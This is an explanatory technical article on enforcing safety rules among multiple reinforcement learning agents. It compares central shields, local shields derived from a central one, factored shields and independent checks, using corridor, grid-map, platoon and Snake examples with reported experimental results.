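# Decentralized and centralized enforcement of safety among many learning agents

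## Joint actions, safety rules and shields

Centralized enforcement of a safety rule uses one system to check the actions of all the learning agents together, while decentralized enforcement gives each agent its own check. Many designs fall between the two. The choice matters because, when agents share a space, whether one agent's action is safe often depends on what the others do at the same moment.

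Whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what another agent does at the same time. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two robots facing each other in a corridor of six cells. The blue robot is in cell 3 and the orange robot is to its right in cell 4. At each time step, each robot moves one cell left or right or stays where it is, so there are nine possible combinations of actions. If orange moves left, the robots collide if blue stays but not if blue also moves left.

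| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue moves left | safe | safe | safe |
| Blue stays | collision | safe | safe |
| Blue moves right | collision | collision | safe |

Each cell of the table is a joint action, the combination of actions that all agents take at one time step. Either robot can always back away safely, but the safety of every other move depends on the partner's move. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) attributes the difficulty of multi-agent safety to the fact that an agent's own choice of action does not determine the joint action.

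The robots are agents, meaning systems that observe their surroundings and act on them. The state is the situation at a given time, here the positions of the two robots. An agent's policy gives the probability that it will choose each available action in each state. In reinforcement learning, an agent finds a policy by trial and error, using a number called the reward that it receives after each step. A robot in the corridor earns 10 for reaching either end and loses 1 for a collision. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. With several learners, the next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action, so a policy that worked before may fail once another agent's policy changes.

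### Safety and progress

A safety rule requires that something bad never happens, while a progress requirement, which computer scientists call a liveness property, requires that something good eventually happens. Lamport (1977) drew this distinction in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* for programs that run several processes at once, because the two need quite different proofs.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a precise distinction between safety and liveness. It treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states. A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at an identifiable step, after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. The paper also proves that every requirement is the combination of a safety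 property and a liveness property. In "Reach the end of the corridor without ever colliding", for example, avoiding collisions is the safety property and reaching the end is the liveness property.

The distinction between safety and liveness properties is not always intuitive. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, classifies "the drone must reach its target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, because a drone that has not arrived by minute 30 has clearly failed. Without the deadline, the requirement is a liveness property, because a drone that has not arrived yet might still arrive later.

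A runtime check can guarantee a safety rule by intervening before the rule is broken, but it cannot guarantee progress in the same way. Two robots that never move will satisfy a no-collision rule forever. In Yang and Yoshida's experiments, two robots moved at random on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles. Without any check, 73% of runs ended in a collision and in 27% both robots reached their targets. A cautious check that mostly held the robots in place prevented all collisions, but only about 5% of runs reached the targets. A less restrictive check, with robots that could observe two cells around them, also prevented all collisions and let 93% of runs succeed. A collision count is therefore of little use for judging a safety mechanism without the share of finished tasks.

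### Why a penalty is not enough

The usual way to teach a learning agent to avoid something is to subtract reward whenever it happens. The agent can still come out ahead if the violation earns it enough reward. In the corridor, a robot that collides once and then reaches an end still totals 9 when later rewards count in full, while a robot that never moves totals 0. More generally, suppose a shortcut gains b in reward and causes a collision with probability p. A penalty of c deters the agent only if pc is larger than b. Raising c lowers the probability of collision that is worth accepting, but no finite c brings it to zero. The agent also has to incur the penalty during training to learn about it.

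ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested whether raising the penalty for collisions would prevent them, using four small grid maps on which two robots had to reach their targets. With independent Q-learning, in which each robot learns the value of its own actions and ignores the other robot, higher penalties did not guarantee collision-free runs after training. They also made the robots slower, and on two of the maps the robots learned to give up on their targets. A method that takes the other robot into account where conflicts arise did much better, but at a penalty of 30 it still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions, depending on the map. Some of those collisions may come from the 5% exploration rate that the experimenters kept during evaluation, but a safety guarantee should hold under random moves too.

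Penalties are sometimes enough to prevent collisions. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis trained robots on the same four maps for 2.5 million steps, again with a penalty of 30. From fixed starting positions, the robots had no collisions on two maps over 100 test episodes, but averaged 12.3 and 4.8 collisions on the other two. A designer cannot know beforehand which kind of map the robots will encounter.

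### Shielding a single agent

Shielding forbids unsafe actions instead of penalizing them. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Shield Synthesis* for hardware designs too complex to verify as a whole. Engineers attach a small component that monitors the design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it would break one of a few critical rules. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied shielding to a single learning agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

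Their method needs a model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The model can be coarse because it only has to cover what bears on the rule. For collisions in a corridor, it needs only the distance between the robots, not their goals. Before learning starts, an algorithm computes the shield from the rule and the model by solving a game between the agent and its environment, a step called synthesis. The shield must never let the rule be broken, and it must interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if the action could lead to a violation.

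The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. At every step, a preemptive shield removes the unsafe actions and gives the agent a list of the remaining ones. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

Könighofer and colleagues compare preemptive and post-posed shields mainly by convenience. A preemptive shield leaves the final choice to the learner, but needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. A post-posed shield works with almost anything, including an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. But when the shield replaces an action during training, it is unclear which action should get credit for the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers. The agent can receive a punishment for the unsafe proposal, or it can credit the proposal with whatever reward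 the replacement brought. Punishment gives the agent a reason to stop proposing unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that it will, while crediting the proposal may lead the agent to keep proposing them because they are followed by good rewards. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases.

Agents can come to depend heavily on such a mechanism. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots with a standard algorithm behind a safety filter, which does for continuous motion what a post-posed shield does for discrete moves. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. The filter had turned many different proposals into the same safe movement, so the learner had never experienced the consequences of the unsafe ones.

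Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car, with and without a shield, to drive around a block without touching the walls. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. Computing the shield took two seconds. Shields often speed up learning, but not always. Könighofer and colleagues note that a restrictive shield can keep an agent from exploring states that would have helped it generalize.

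### Looking ahead

A shield that only checked whether the next state is safe would fail in many ordinary situations. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

For example, suppose the car moves as many cells per step as its speed, and braking lowers the speed by one per step. At speed 3, a car that brakes at once travels 2 cells, then 1, then stops, so it needs 3 free cells. If it has exactly 3 free cells before the edge and holds its speed, it lands on the last one, and the action would pass a check of the next state alone. But the car then goes over the edge on the next step, because even with full braking it moves 2 more cells. A proper shield rejects the earlier action. Könighofer and colleagues call a state dangerous if the environment can force a violation from it whatever the agent does, and a shield has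 to keep the agent out of dangerous states as well as unsafe ones.

The same reasoning applies where nothing is moving. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds and may admit 2 litres a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank is still safe at that moment.

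A shield that looks ahead can also need memory. Melcer and colleagues simulated two particles with momentum that had to avoid colliding or drifting too far apart. The agents could observe their relative position but not their relative speed. From random starting positions, unshielded agents averaged about 116 violations over 100 test episodes. Shielded agents had none, because the shields calculated the speed from successive positions.

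The shield relies entirely on the model to look ahead, so its guarantee is only as good as the model. If the model leaves out wind, the shield does not protect against wind. Melcer and colleagues report that, even for simple grid worlds, they wrote several versions of their environment models, each with subtle but serious bugs, before they had accurate ones.

### What "centralized" can mean

With several agents, "centralized" can refer to where the safety check is computed, where safety is enforced at runtime, or what information the enforcer has. A design can be centralized in one of these respects and decentralized in another.

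In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli certify the obligations of all agents together before deployment. Each agent then runs its own list of permitted actions with no central control. Enforcers can also be computed locally. In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), each agent computes new ones on board when it needs them, using information only about the agents in its communication group. Gadipudi and colleagues drop enforcement at deployment. During training, they use a central filter that needs every robot's state and proposed action, and they teach the robots to imitate it. The deployed robots then act on what they sense nearby. They had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes, and the paper proves limits on how far such robots can stray past their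 safety margin, but no mechanism remains to block an unsafe action.

Four designs cover most of the ground.

| Design | Computation of the check | Enforcement at runtime | Information at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | For all agents together | In one place, on the joint action | State and proposed actions of all agents |
| Local shields derived from a central one | For all agents together, then split | At each agent | What that agent observes |
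| Factored shields | For each part of the environment | In each part, on the agents there | States and proposed actions in that part, and requests to enter or leave |
| Independent local checks | For each agent alone | At each agent | What that agent observes |

In the corridor example, a central shield receives both robots' proposed actions and can allow all six safe joint actions. If the blue robot proposes to stay and the orange robot proposes to move left, the shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues makes both stay and penalizes orange.

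Local shields derived from a central one cannot compare the robots' proposed moves, so each robot needs a list of moves that are safe in any combination with the other's list. Blue might have "left" and "stay", and orange "stay" and "right", which makes four safe joint actions. Local shields can still use information about other robots, as in the grid tests of Melcer and colleagues, where each robot's shield used the relative position of both robots. Yang and Yoshida's shields use less information. Each tracks all the situations consistent with what its own robot has observed so far.

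Each factored shield covers part of the corridor rather than a fixed group of robots. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues assign one shield to cells 1 to 3 and another to cells 4 to 6, and the orange robot can cross from cell 4 to cell 3 only if both shields allow it.

An independent local check makes no assumptions about the other robot, so it permits a move only if the move is safe whatever the other robot does. The only permitted move is then "left" for blue and "right" for orange, so both robots have to retreat. If there is a wall behind blue, blue cannot retreat, and its check permits no move.

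## The case for one shield over all agents

Even with a wall behind blue, a central shield could keep both robots in place or let both move right, because it checks their moves together. The main argument for central enforcement is that the shield never has to forbid a safe joint action just because one robot's part of it would be dangerous if the other robot moved differently.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) restates a result from game theory. For a given model and safety rule, there is a single most permissive shield, which allows every action that any correct shield would allow. Merging correct shields is safe when they act on joint actions, but not when each robot has its own list of allowed actions. In the corridor, it is safe to allow both robots only "left" or both only "right". If a designer merges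 these lists, each robot may go either way, and they collide when blue goes right and orange goes left.

Adalat and colleagues tested six safety rules, three of which allowed no ordinary set of separate shields. They could still train a shielded learner under central control on all six tasks, and they used its reward as the upper reference point for their own decentralized method.

A central shield also receives every agent's proposal, so it can look for the smallest correction. Single-agent shields already had to leave safe actions alone, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues add that a correction must change as few agents' actions as possible. They call this combination minimal interference. Suppose blue proposes to move right and orange to move left. Stopping both robots is safe but changes two actions. Sending both left changes only blue's action, and sending both right changes only orange's,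 so the shield must pick one of those options. If two robots in a fleet of 50 are about to collide, the other 48 can usually carry on.

Several corrections can satisfy minimal interference, and they can differ in which robot gives way. If the blue robot proposes to stay and the orange robot proposes to move left, three corrections each change only one action: orange stays, orange moves right, or blue moves left ahead of orange. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield stops orange and penalizes it, although moving blue would have met the requirement equally well. Which robot is delayed and penalized therefore depends on how the program breaks ties.

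One shield is also easier to audit. Bloem and colleagues observe that the critical properties of a complex system tend to be few and relatively easy to specify. An auditor of a central shield examines one model, one rule and one record of corrections, and does not have to show that several shields are safe in combination. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe what their central shield does at each step in six lines of pseudocode, but need 48 for their factored shields. The finished shield may be a table far too large to read, though, so an audit would have to concentrate on the model, the rule and the program that computes the table.

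### From a safety rule to allowed joint actions

In the corridor, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' model tracks only the distance d, blue's cell number minus orange's, so d = −1 when blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4. They use a finite automaton to describe how d changes. This is a diagram with a fixed number of states and an arrow between states for each event. With blue's action written first, (stay, left) changes d from −1 to 0, where the robots share a cell, while (stay, stay) leaves d at −1.

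The safety rule is a temporal logic formula. It requires that the distance d is never 0, and that the robots never choose (stay, left), (right, left) or (right, stay) when d = −1, or the mirror images of these when d = 1. The formula has to exclude (right, left) explicitly because that pair would make the robots swap cells, changing d from −1 to 1 without it being 0. A rule that only forbade sharing a cell would therefore let the robots drive through each other. An algorithm translates the formula into another automaton, which leaves its safe states as soon as a violation occurs.

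Running the two automata side by side gives a two-player game between the environment and the agents. In each round, the environment picks an observation l, the agents pick a joint action a, and the game moves from state g to state δ(g, l, a). The agents win if the game always stays in F, the set of states in which nobody has broken the rule. The shield is central because all the agents together form one player. In the game for an independent local check, the other agents would be part of the environment.

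The next step is to find the winning region W, the states from which the agents can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The standard method starts with all safe states and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force the game out of the remainder:

W₀ = F

Wₖ₊₁ = {g in Wₖ : for every l the model allows, some a gives δ(g, l, a) in Wₖ}

Because there are finitely many states, a pass eventually removes none, and the remaining states form W. These repeated passes let the shield account for later steps. When one empty cell separates the robots (d = −2), the formula lists no forbidden actions, but (right, left) would bring both robots into the middle cell. The resulting state is not in W, so the shield blocks that joint action.

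At runtime the shield lets a joint action a through if δ(g, l, a) is in W. Otherwise it substitutes a joint action that leads into W and differs from a in as few agents' actions as possible. For example, at d = −1 it replaces (stay, left) with (stay, stay). The game stays safe because it starts in W, every joint action the shield outputs keeps it there, and W contains only safe states. This proof does not depend on how the agents learn.

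### Two robots on four maps

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the central shield on the four grid maps mentioned earlier. Each of the two robots could stay still or move up, down, left or right. A robot received 100 for reaching its target and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other robot. Both robots used CQ-learning, the more successful of the two methods in the penalty tests. The experimenters trained the robots for 1,000 episodes, evaluated them for 10 and averaged the results over 10 independent runs.

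| Map | Shortest possible route (steps) | Steps, no shield | Steps, central shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, central shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 0.20 | 0 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 0.90 | 0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 0.30 | 0 |

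The shield prevented every collision in both training and evaluation. On three maps, the shielded robots also reached their targets sooner than unshielded ones, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute partly to the shield removing unsafe actions that can destabilize learning. On the Pentagon map, the shielded robots took about one step longer and earned almost the same reward.

The large improvement on the MIT map reflects CQ-learning's weakness there as much as the shield's benefit. Independent Q-learning without a shield did better on that map than CQ-learning with one, averaging 20.84 steps and a reward of 77.33, and it also had no collisions. But it averaged between 11.6 and 72.6 collisions on the other three maps. The shield's advantage is that it prevented collisions on all four.

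Computing each shield took less than two minutes. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried to synthesize central shields for more than two robots on these maps but failed.

### Why more agents are so expensive

If each of N agents has m actions, there are mᴺ joint actions (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). With five actions each, two robots have 25 joint actions, five have 3,125 and ten have 9,765,625.

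The same growth in joint actions affects learning. In a pursuit task in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026), a central learner had 25 joint actions to evaluate in each state, while an independent learner had 5. The central learner tried a much smaller share of its actions than the independent learner did. A central shield does not require central learning, because each robot can still learn about its own five actions while the shield handles the combinations.

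The shield has to classify every joint action as safe or unsafe in every state, however, and the number of states also grows with the number of robots. On a map with 50 free cells, two robots have 50² = 2,500 combinations of positions, if the model tracks exact positions and allows shared cells. With 25 joint actions in each state, that makes 62,500 cases to classify. Three robots have about 15.6 million cases and four have 3.9 billion. Each extra robot multiplies the number by 250, so a computer a thousand times as powerful can handle only one more robot.

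A plain table for three robots would easily fit in the 16 GB of memory that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had. Their failure at three robots may therefore be partly due to their general-purpose synthesis tool, and a specialized program might have handled three or even four. With ten robots there are nearly 10²⁴ cases, too many for any program to list.

Computing time can grow even faster. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) gives a worst-case bound proportional to |S|²·|A| for the classical safety game, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For rules that depend on the last k states, as limits on acceleration can, the bound is |S|ᵏ⁺¹·|A|. Both bounds assume that any state can follow any other. Robots that move one cell at a time can reach only a few states in one step, and the paper shows how to reduce the computation by considering only histories that can occur,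 but the number of combined positions still grows exponentially with the number of robots.

### Shrinking the model

The obvious remedy is a coarser model. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images could be enough to build a shield for a search-and-rescue mission, though not to plan the mission. In the corridor, using the distance instead of both positions reduces 36 combinations to 11.

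But a model that tracks only the distance between the robots leaves out where the walls are. Suppose a robot that drives into an end wall stays where it is. If orange is in cell 6 and blue is in cell 5, and both try to move right, orange cannot move and blue runs into it, but the distance model predicts that they stay one cell apart. The designer can fix this by assuming that there might always be a wall next to the robots, and so forbidding (right, right) and (left, left) whenever they are adjacent. That leaves only four of the six safe joint actions, the same four that the local shields in the previous section allowed. With the coarser model, the central shield in this example therefore loses either its guarantee or its whole advantage in permissiveness.

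The full model can also be stored more compactly. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) points out that synthesis takes only polynomial time in the size of the game, so the obstacle is the game's size, especially with several agents in the environment. It recommends decision diagrams, which store repeated patterns in a large table only once. They lose no information, but the space they save depends on how regular the table is.

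*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the model into connected submodels and computes their shields in parallel. This should help most when the parts interact little, and a crowd of robots that can all collide with each other is a much harder case.

### Computing the shield while the agents move

Most of the states that a full shield covers never occur in practice. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compute the shield during operation, and only for the near future. Their shield protects one agent that moves among others, and it needs a model of how likely the others are to take each route. While the agent travels to its next junction, the shield computes what could happen before it arrives and for a fixed number of steps afterwards (the horizon). For each route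 out of the junction, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of a violation. It then blocks the routes that are too risky compared with the safest one.

They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors and must not run into the other. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps the slowest took about 3 seconds, and near 30 steps the average was over 10 seconds, because the time grows exponentially with the horizon. An earlier shield for a comparable setting had taken about six hours to compute in advance with a horizon of 10. With a horizon of 15, the shielded snake never lost a game through a collision during training. The policy it learned won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for a policy learned without the shield.

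The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can reach a state where every available action is likely to lead to a violation, in which case the shield allows the least risky one. They give no upper limit on computing time, so the agent must be able to wait. The method scales better to large maps than to many agents, since each additional snake multiplies the number of states the shield must examine.

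Like the robots that Gadipudi and colleagues trained behind a filter, the Snake agents came to depend on their shield. In a version of the game that rewarded risky play, agents trained with the shield won 906 of 1,000 games when it was on and 698 when it was off. Agents trained without the shield won 870 games with it off. If a central shield failed, every agent that had learned behind it would lose its protection at once.

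*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) starts by giving each agent its own shield, which covers the states it can reach within a short horizon of k steps. When agents come close to each other, their shields merge into one central shield for the group, which splits again when they move apart. In two simulated tasks with 4, 8 and 12 agents and known dynamics, there were no collisions in testing. With 12 agents, the same learning algorithm with only a penalty for collisions averaged 38 in one task and 44 in the other. When the method had to learn the dynamics from experience, its safety rate stayed above 90% with eight agents, but safety was not guaranteed. If all the agents gather in one place, the method becomes a single central shield with the usual drawbacks. Xiao and colleagues did not analyse how its computing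 time grows.

Xiao and colleagues offer a proof of safety for known dynamics, but Brorholt and colleagues object that looking k steps ahead does not guarantee safety indefinitely. Suppose the car from the previous section is at speed 5 with 8 free cells before the cliff. If it brakes, it travels 4 cells, then 3, and is still on the road after two steps. A shield with a two-step horizon would accept this state, although the car will go over the edge on the third step. Xiao and colleagues' proof relies on recomputing the shield before it expires, but recomputing cannot help a car that can no longer stop in time. The horizon must be at least as long as the longest manoeuvre that safety might require.

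### Using a backup policy for some of the agents

A backup policy can replace the search through possible futures with a single simulation before each step. The designer supplies a simple manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt, and the shield simulates the agents' proposed step followed by that manoeuvre. If the agents could still stop safely, they may take the step. If not, they use the backup immediately, which the previous check showed to be safe. The guarantee has no time limit because stationary robots remain safe.

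This shield works badly when it treats a group as one large robot, because when one robot has to brake, they all do. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) switches only some of the robots to the backup. In its example, three robots are moving and the middle one is heading for an obstacle. The shield makes the middle robot brake and simulates again. Now the robot on the right would hit the middle one, so the shield makes the right one brake too. The next simulation is safe, so the robot on the left keeps moving.

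With N robots there are 2ᴺ ways to choose which ones brake, and finding the best could mean trying them all. Zhang and colleagues instead use a greedy search that starts with no robots braking and adds those that a simulation shows to be in danger. If the search gets stuck, every robot brakes. Ten robots need at most 11 simulations per step, compared with 1,024 possible choices. The search can stop more robots than necessary, so it does not guarantee minimal interference. Brorholt and colleagues dismiss the method as unscalable because it is still centralized. Their criticism is fair for communication, since one computer needs the state of every robot, but the greedy search avoids the exponential growth in computation.

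Zhang and colleagues tested the method with three or four robots and as many obstacles, over 500 episodes for each combination. With four robots and four obstacles, the learned policy alone kept robots safe less than half the time. Both the greedy method and the version that stops everyone kept all robots safe in every episode, but the greedy method often got about ten times as many robots to their goals. The greedy method got nearly as many robots to their goals as the learned policy alone when there were three robots, but far fewer when there were four, probably because more encounters between robots meant more braking. The safety proof assumes that the model of the robots' motion is correct and contains no randomness, and that the robots start in a state from which they can stop safely.

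Methods of this kind share a further limitation, which the review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) calls "safety evaluation on backup". The shield allows a proposed action only if the backup manoeuvre would work afterwards. If the backup is braking, the shield will reject an action that leaves a robot too close to an obstacle to stop, even if the robot could easily steer around it. A better backup would let the shield allow more actions, but the designer has to find one.

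*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a central filter that intervenes more gently than model predictive shielding, though it also relies on a joint backup manoeuvre for all vehicles. When the vehicles' proposed controls fail the check, the filter changes them to the closest controls that pass instead of switching to the backup. If the vehicles start in a state from which the backup keeps them safe, the filter always has at least one solution, because the backup satisfies all the safety constraints at once.

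## The case for a separate shield on each agent

A robot with a local shield looks up its own list of allowed actions and moves without waiting to exchange messages with a central computer. Melcer (2025) points out in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* that reliable communication is not always available. Even robots that normally exchange messages need a safe fallback in case of hardware failure or radio interference, so local shields may be useful even in a fleet with a central shield.

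A failed local shield also does less damage than a failed central one. If one shield fails in a fleet of 50, the other 49 robots still have theirs. The unshielded robot can hit its neighbours, whose lists are safe only if it keeps to its own, but robots far away are unaffected. An error in the model is more serious because it affects every local shield computed from that model.

A third advantage is that local shields can be much cheaper to compute, since each covers only the few variables that one agent observes.

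### Two properties that local shields need

Melcer and colleagues give two reasons why agents behind a central shield have to communicate. One is that the safety of one agent's action can depend on what the others do, as in the corridor. Their own example is a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. Suppose ten agents each decide whether to press a button, and the number of presses must be even. A central shield can allow 512 of the 1,024 joint actions, but local shields can together allow only one. If any agent were free to press or not, one of its two choices would make the total odd.

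Without communication, the allowed joint actions must therefore form a Cartesian set, in which every combination of the agents' individually allowed actions is safe. For the button rule, this means fixing every agent's choice in advance.

The other reason agents may need to communicate is that the shield has memory. A central shield's next internal state may depend on the joint action, so an agent that cannot see the others' actions may not know which state the shield is in. Melcer and colleagues imagine several agents that each control a water valve. Everyone can observe the flow through every valve, but an open valve only lets water through some of the time. If no water flows, the other agents cannot tell whether the valve is open or closed, so they could not use a shield whose next state depends on it. Melcer and colleagues call a shield unambiguous if each agent can work out the shield's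 next state from what it observes, without seeing the others' actions.

### Splitting a central shield

Computing local shields directly is hard, and in some settings it may be undecidable, meaning no algorithm could solve every case. Melcer and colleagues therefore compute a central shield first and then split it. Starting with a central shield doesn't rule out any solutions, because any set of working local shields together forms a central shield.

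A trivial way to split the shield is to pick one safe joint action for every state in advance and give each agent its part. This is safe but leaves the agents nothing to learn. The algorithm of Melcer and colleagues starts from such a joint action and tries to add individual actions one at a time. It accepts an action only if every joint action it makes possible is safe and all agents can still track the shield's state.

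Suppose blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4 of the corridor from the first section. The algorithm might start with both robots staying and then proceed as follows, with blue's action written first.

| Action to add | Joint actions that would become possible | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Blue moves left | (left, stay) | Accept |
| Blue moves right | (right, stay), a collision | Reject |
| Orange moves left | (left, left) and (stay, left), the second a collision | Reject |
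| Orange moves right | (left, right) and (stay, right) | Accept |

The result is the pair of local lists already described, which allow four of the six safe joint actions.

The algorithm gives a different result if it starts with both robots moving left. It cannot add anything to blue's list, because blue would collide with orange by staying or moving right, but it can add both remaining actions to orange's list. Orange may then do anything, while blue must move left. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving orange the right of way. An agent with the right of way must leave the others at least one safe action, and the others must allow for anything it might do.

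These lists allow only three joint actions. The algorithm finds lists that cannot be extended, but they are not necessarily the largest possible. At the corresponding step of their method, Yang and Yoshida choose the largest available Cartesian set, which in this state would give the four joint actions.

Melcer compares right of way to a stop sign, where drivers can all work out who goes first from an order fixed in advance. A weakness of local shields is that they also settle who must give way before any agent proposes a move. If orange has the right of way, blue has to retreat even when orange only wants to stay where it is. Melcer and colleagues suggest shuffling the order in which the algorithm considers the agents, so that priority need not always go to the same one. They acknowledge that such arbitrary choices can affect performance, though not safety.

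### How much the split costs

Melcer and colleagues tested their method with two robots on the four grid maps from the earlier experiments. On average over the shield's states, the central shield allowed 23.30 of the robots' 25 joint actions, and the local shields allowed 22.07.

By that measure, local shields lose about 5% of the safe joint actions. This average makes the loss look small because it includes many states in which the robots are too far apart to collide and neither kind of shield needs to forbid anything. The local shields block 2.93 joint actions on average, and the central shield blocks 1.70. The difference comes from states in which the robots are close together, as in the corridor, where the local shields lose a third of the safe joint actions. How much this matters depends on how often the robots meet.

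Melcer and colleagues also trained robots with each kind of shield, repeating every experiment with ten random seeds. The table shows the average return (the total reward in an episode) and its standard error.

| Map | Central shield, fixed start | Local shields, fixed start | Central shield, random start | Local shields, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 |
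| MIT | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 |
| SUNY | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 |

According to a poster by Melcer (2024), robots with either kind of shield had no collisions in training or evaluation, while unshielded robots had thousands during training.

Melcer and colleagues fairly conclude that neither kind of shield consistently performs better, but the local shields did worse on the Pentagon map. From fixed starting positions, their average return was 7 points lower, with a standard error of 5.8. An error that large suggests that a few of the ten runs went badly, not that all of them were slightly worse. From random starting positions, the gap was 8 points, more than twice the standard error, and the gap on the SUNY map was similarly clear. With fixed starts on SUNY, however, the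 local shields did better. Local shields may lead to lower returns on some maps, but ten runs are too few to measure the difference well.

In the test with two particles that have momentum, local and central shields performed equally well when the agents could observe their relative speed. When they could not, the local shields did better, with returns of about 81 to 83 compared with 71 for the central shield. The restrictions may have made learning easier by leaving the agents fewer actions to explore.

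The main limit of the method is that it needs a central shield as input. The shield for the grid maps had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicate and unreachable ones, and the shield for the particles had 170,348, although both covered only two agents. Computing the grid shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. Splitting time grows linearly with the size of the central shield, so the central computation described in the previous section is still the obstacle, and the method removes only the central controller at runtime. It also assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) drop this assumption in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, but their algorithm sometimes fails to find a shield that exists.

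### Learning the lists from experience

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), do without the central shield, and even without a model, by learning the lists while the agents train. A neural network gives each of an agent's actions a safety score between 0 and 1, and the agent may take any action that scores above 0.5. The networks learn from a combined score for the joint action:

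F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ))

Here Fᵢ is agent i's score for its own action aᵢ in state s, and D is another learned function. The combined score is never lower than the lowest individual score. When a joint action turns out to be unsafe, training pushes the combined score towards 0, which forces down at least one agent's score. In effect, one of the agents loses its part of that joint action in that state. D can give a high score to joint actions that are safe but do not fit into a Cartesian set, without adding them to any agent's list. Each agent's best action is always scaled to a score of 1, so no list is ever empty.

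In a grid world and two kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, unsafe actions per episode fell to zero during training. In the kitchens, the agents earned nearly as much reward as unshielded ones, while agents trained with a large penalty for collisions failed to learn anything useful. But the agents have to collide during training to learn what is unsafe, and nothing guarantees that the final lists are correct. The method also assumes that every state has a safe action, which rules out situations such as a car that can no longer stop in time.

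### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues keep the guarantee without computing a central shield. Their main example is a platoon, a line of cars in a single lane. The front car speeds up and slows down at random, and a separate agent controls each of the others. Each agent chooses once a second whether to accelerate, brake or hold its speed. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The safety rule is that every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

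The natural local rule is for each car to keep its own gap to the car ahead within these limits. A local shield for this rule exists only for the rearmost car. The synthesis algorithm has to allow for anything the other cars might do, and every car except the rearmost could be hit from behind. In the model, a collision stops both cars, and a stopped car cannot get out of the way if the car ahead reverses into it, which the model permits. Letting a car observe the gap behind it would not help, because it cannot make the car behind brake.

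The shield becomes possible once the car can assume that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield on the car behind guarantees. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves a system safe by showing that each part meets its guarantee as long as the other parts meet theirs.

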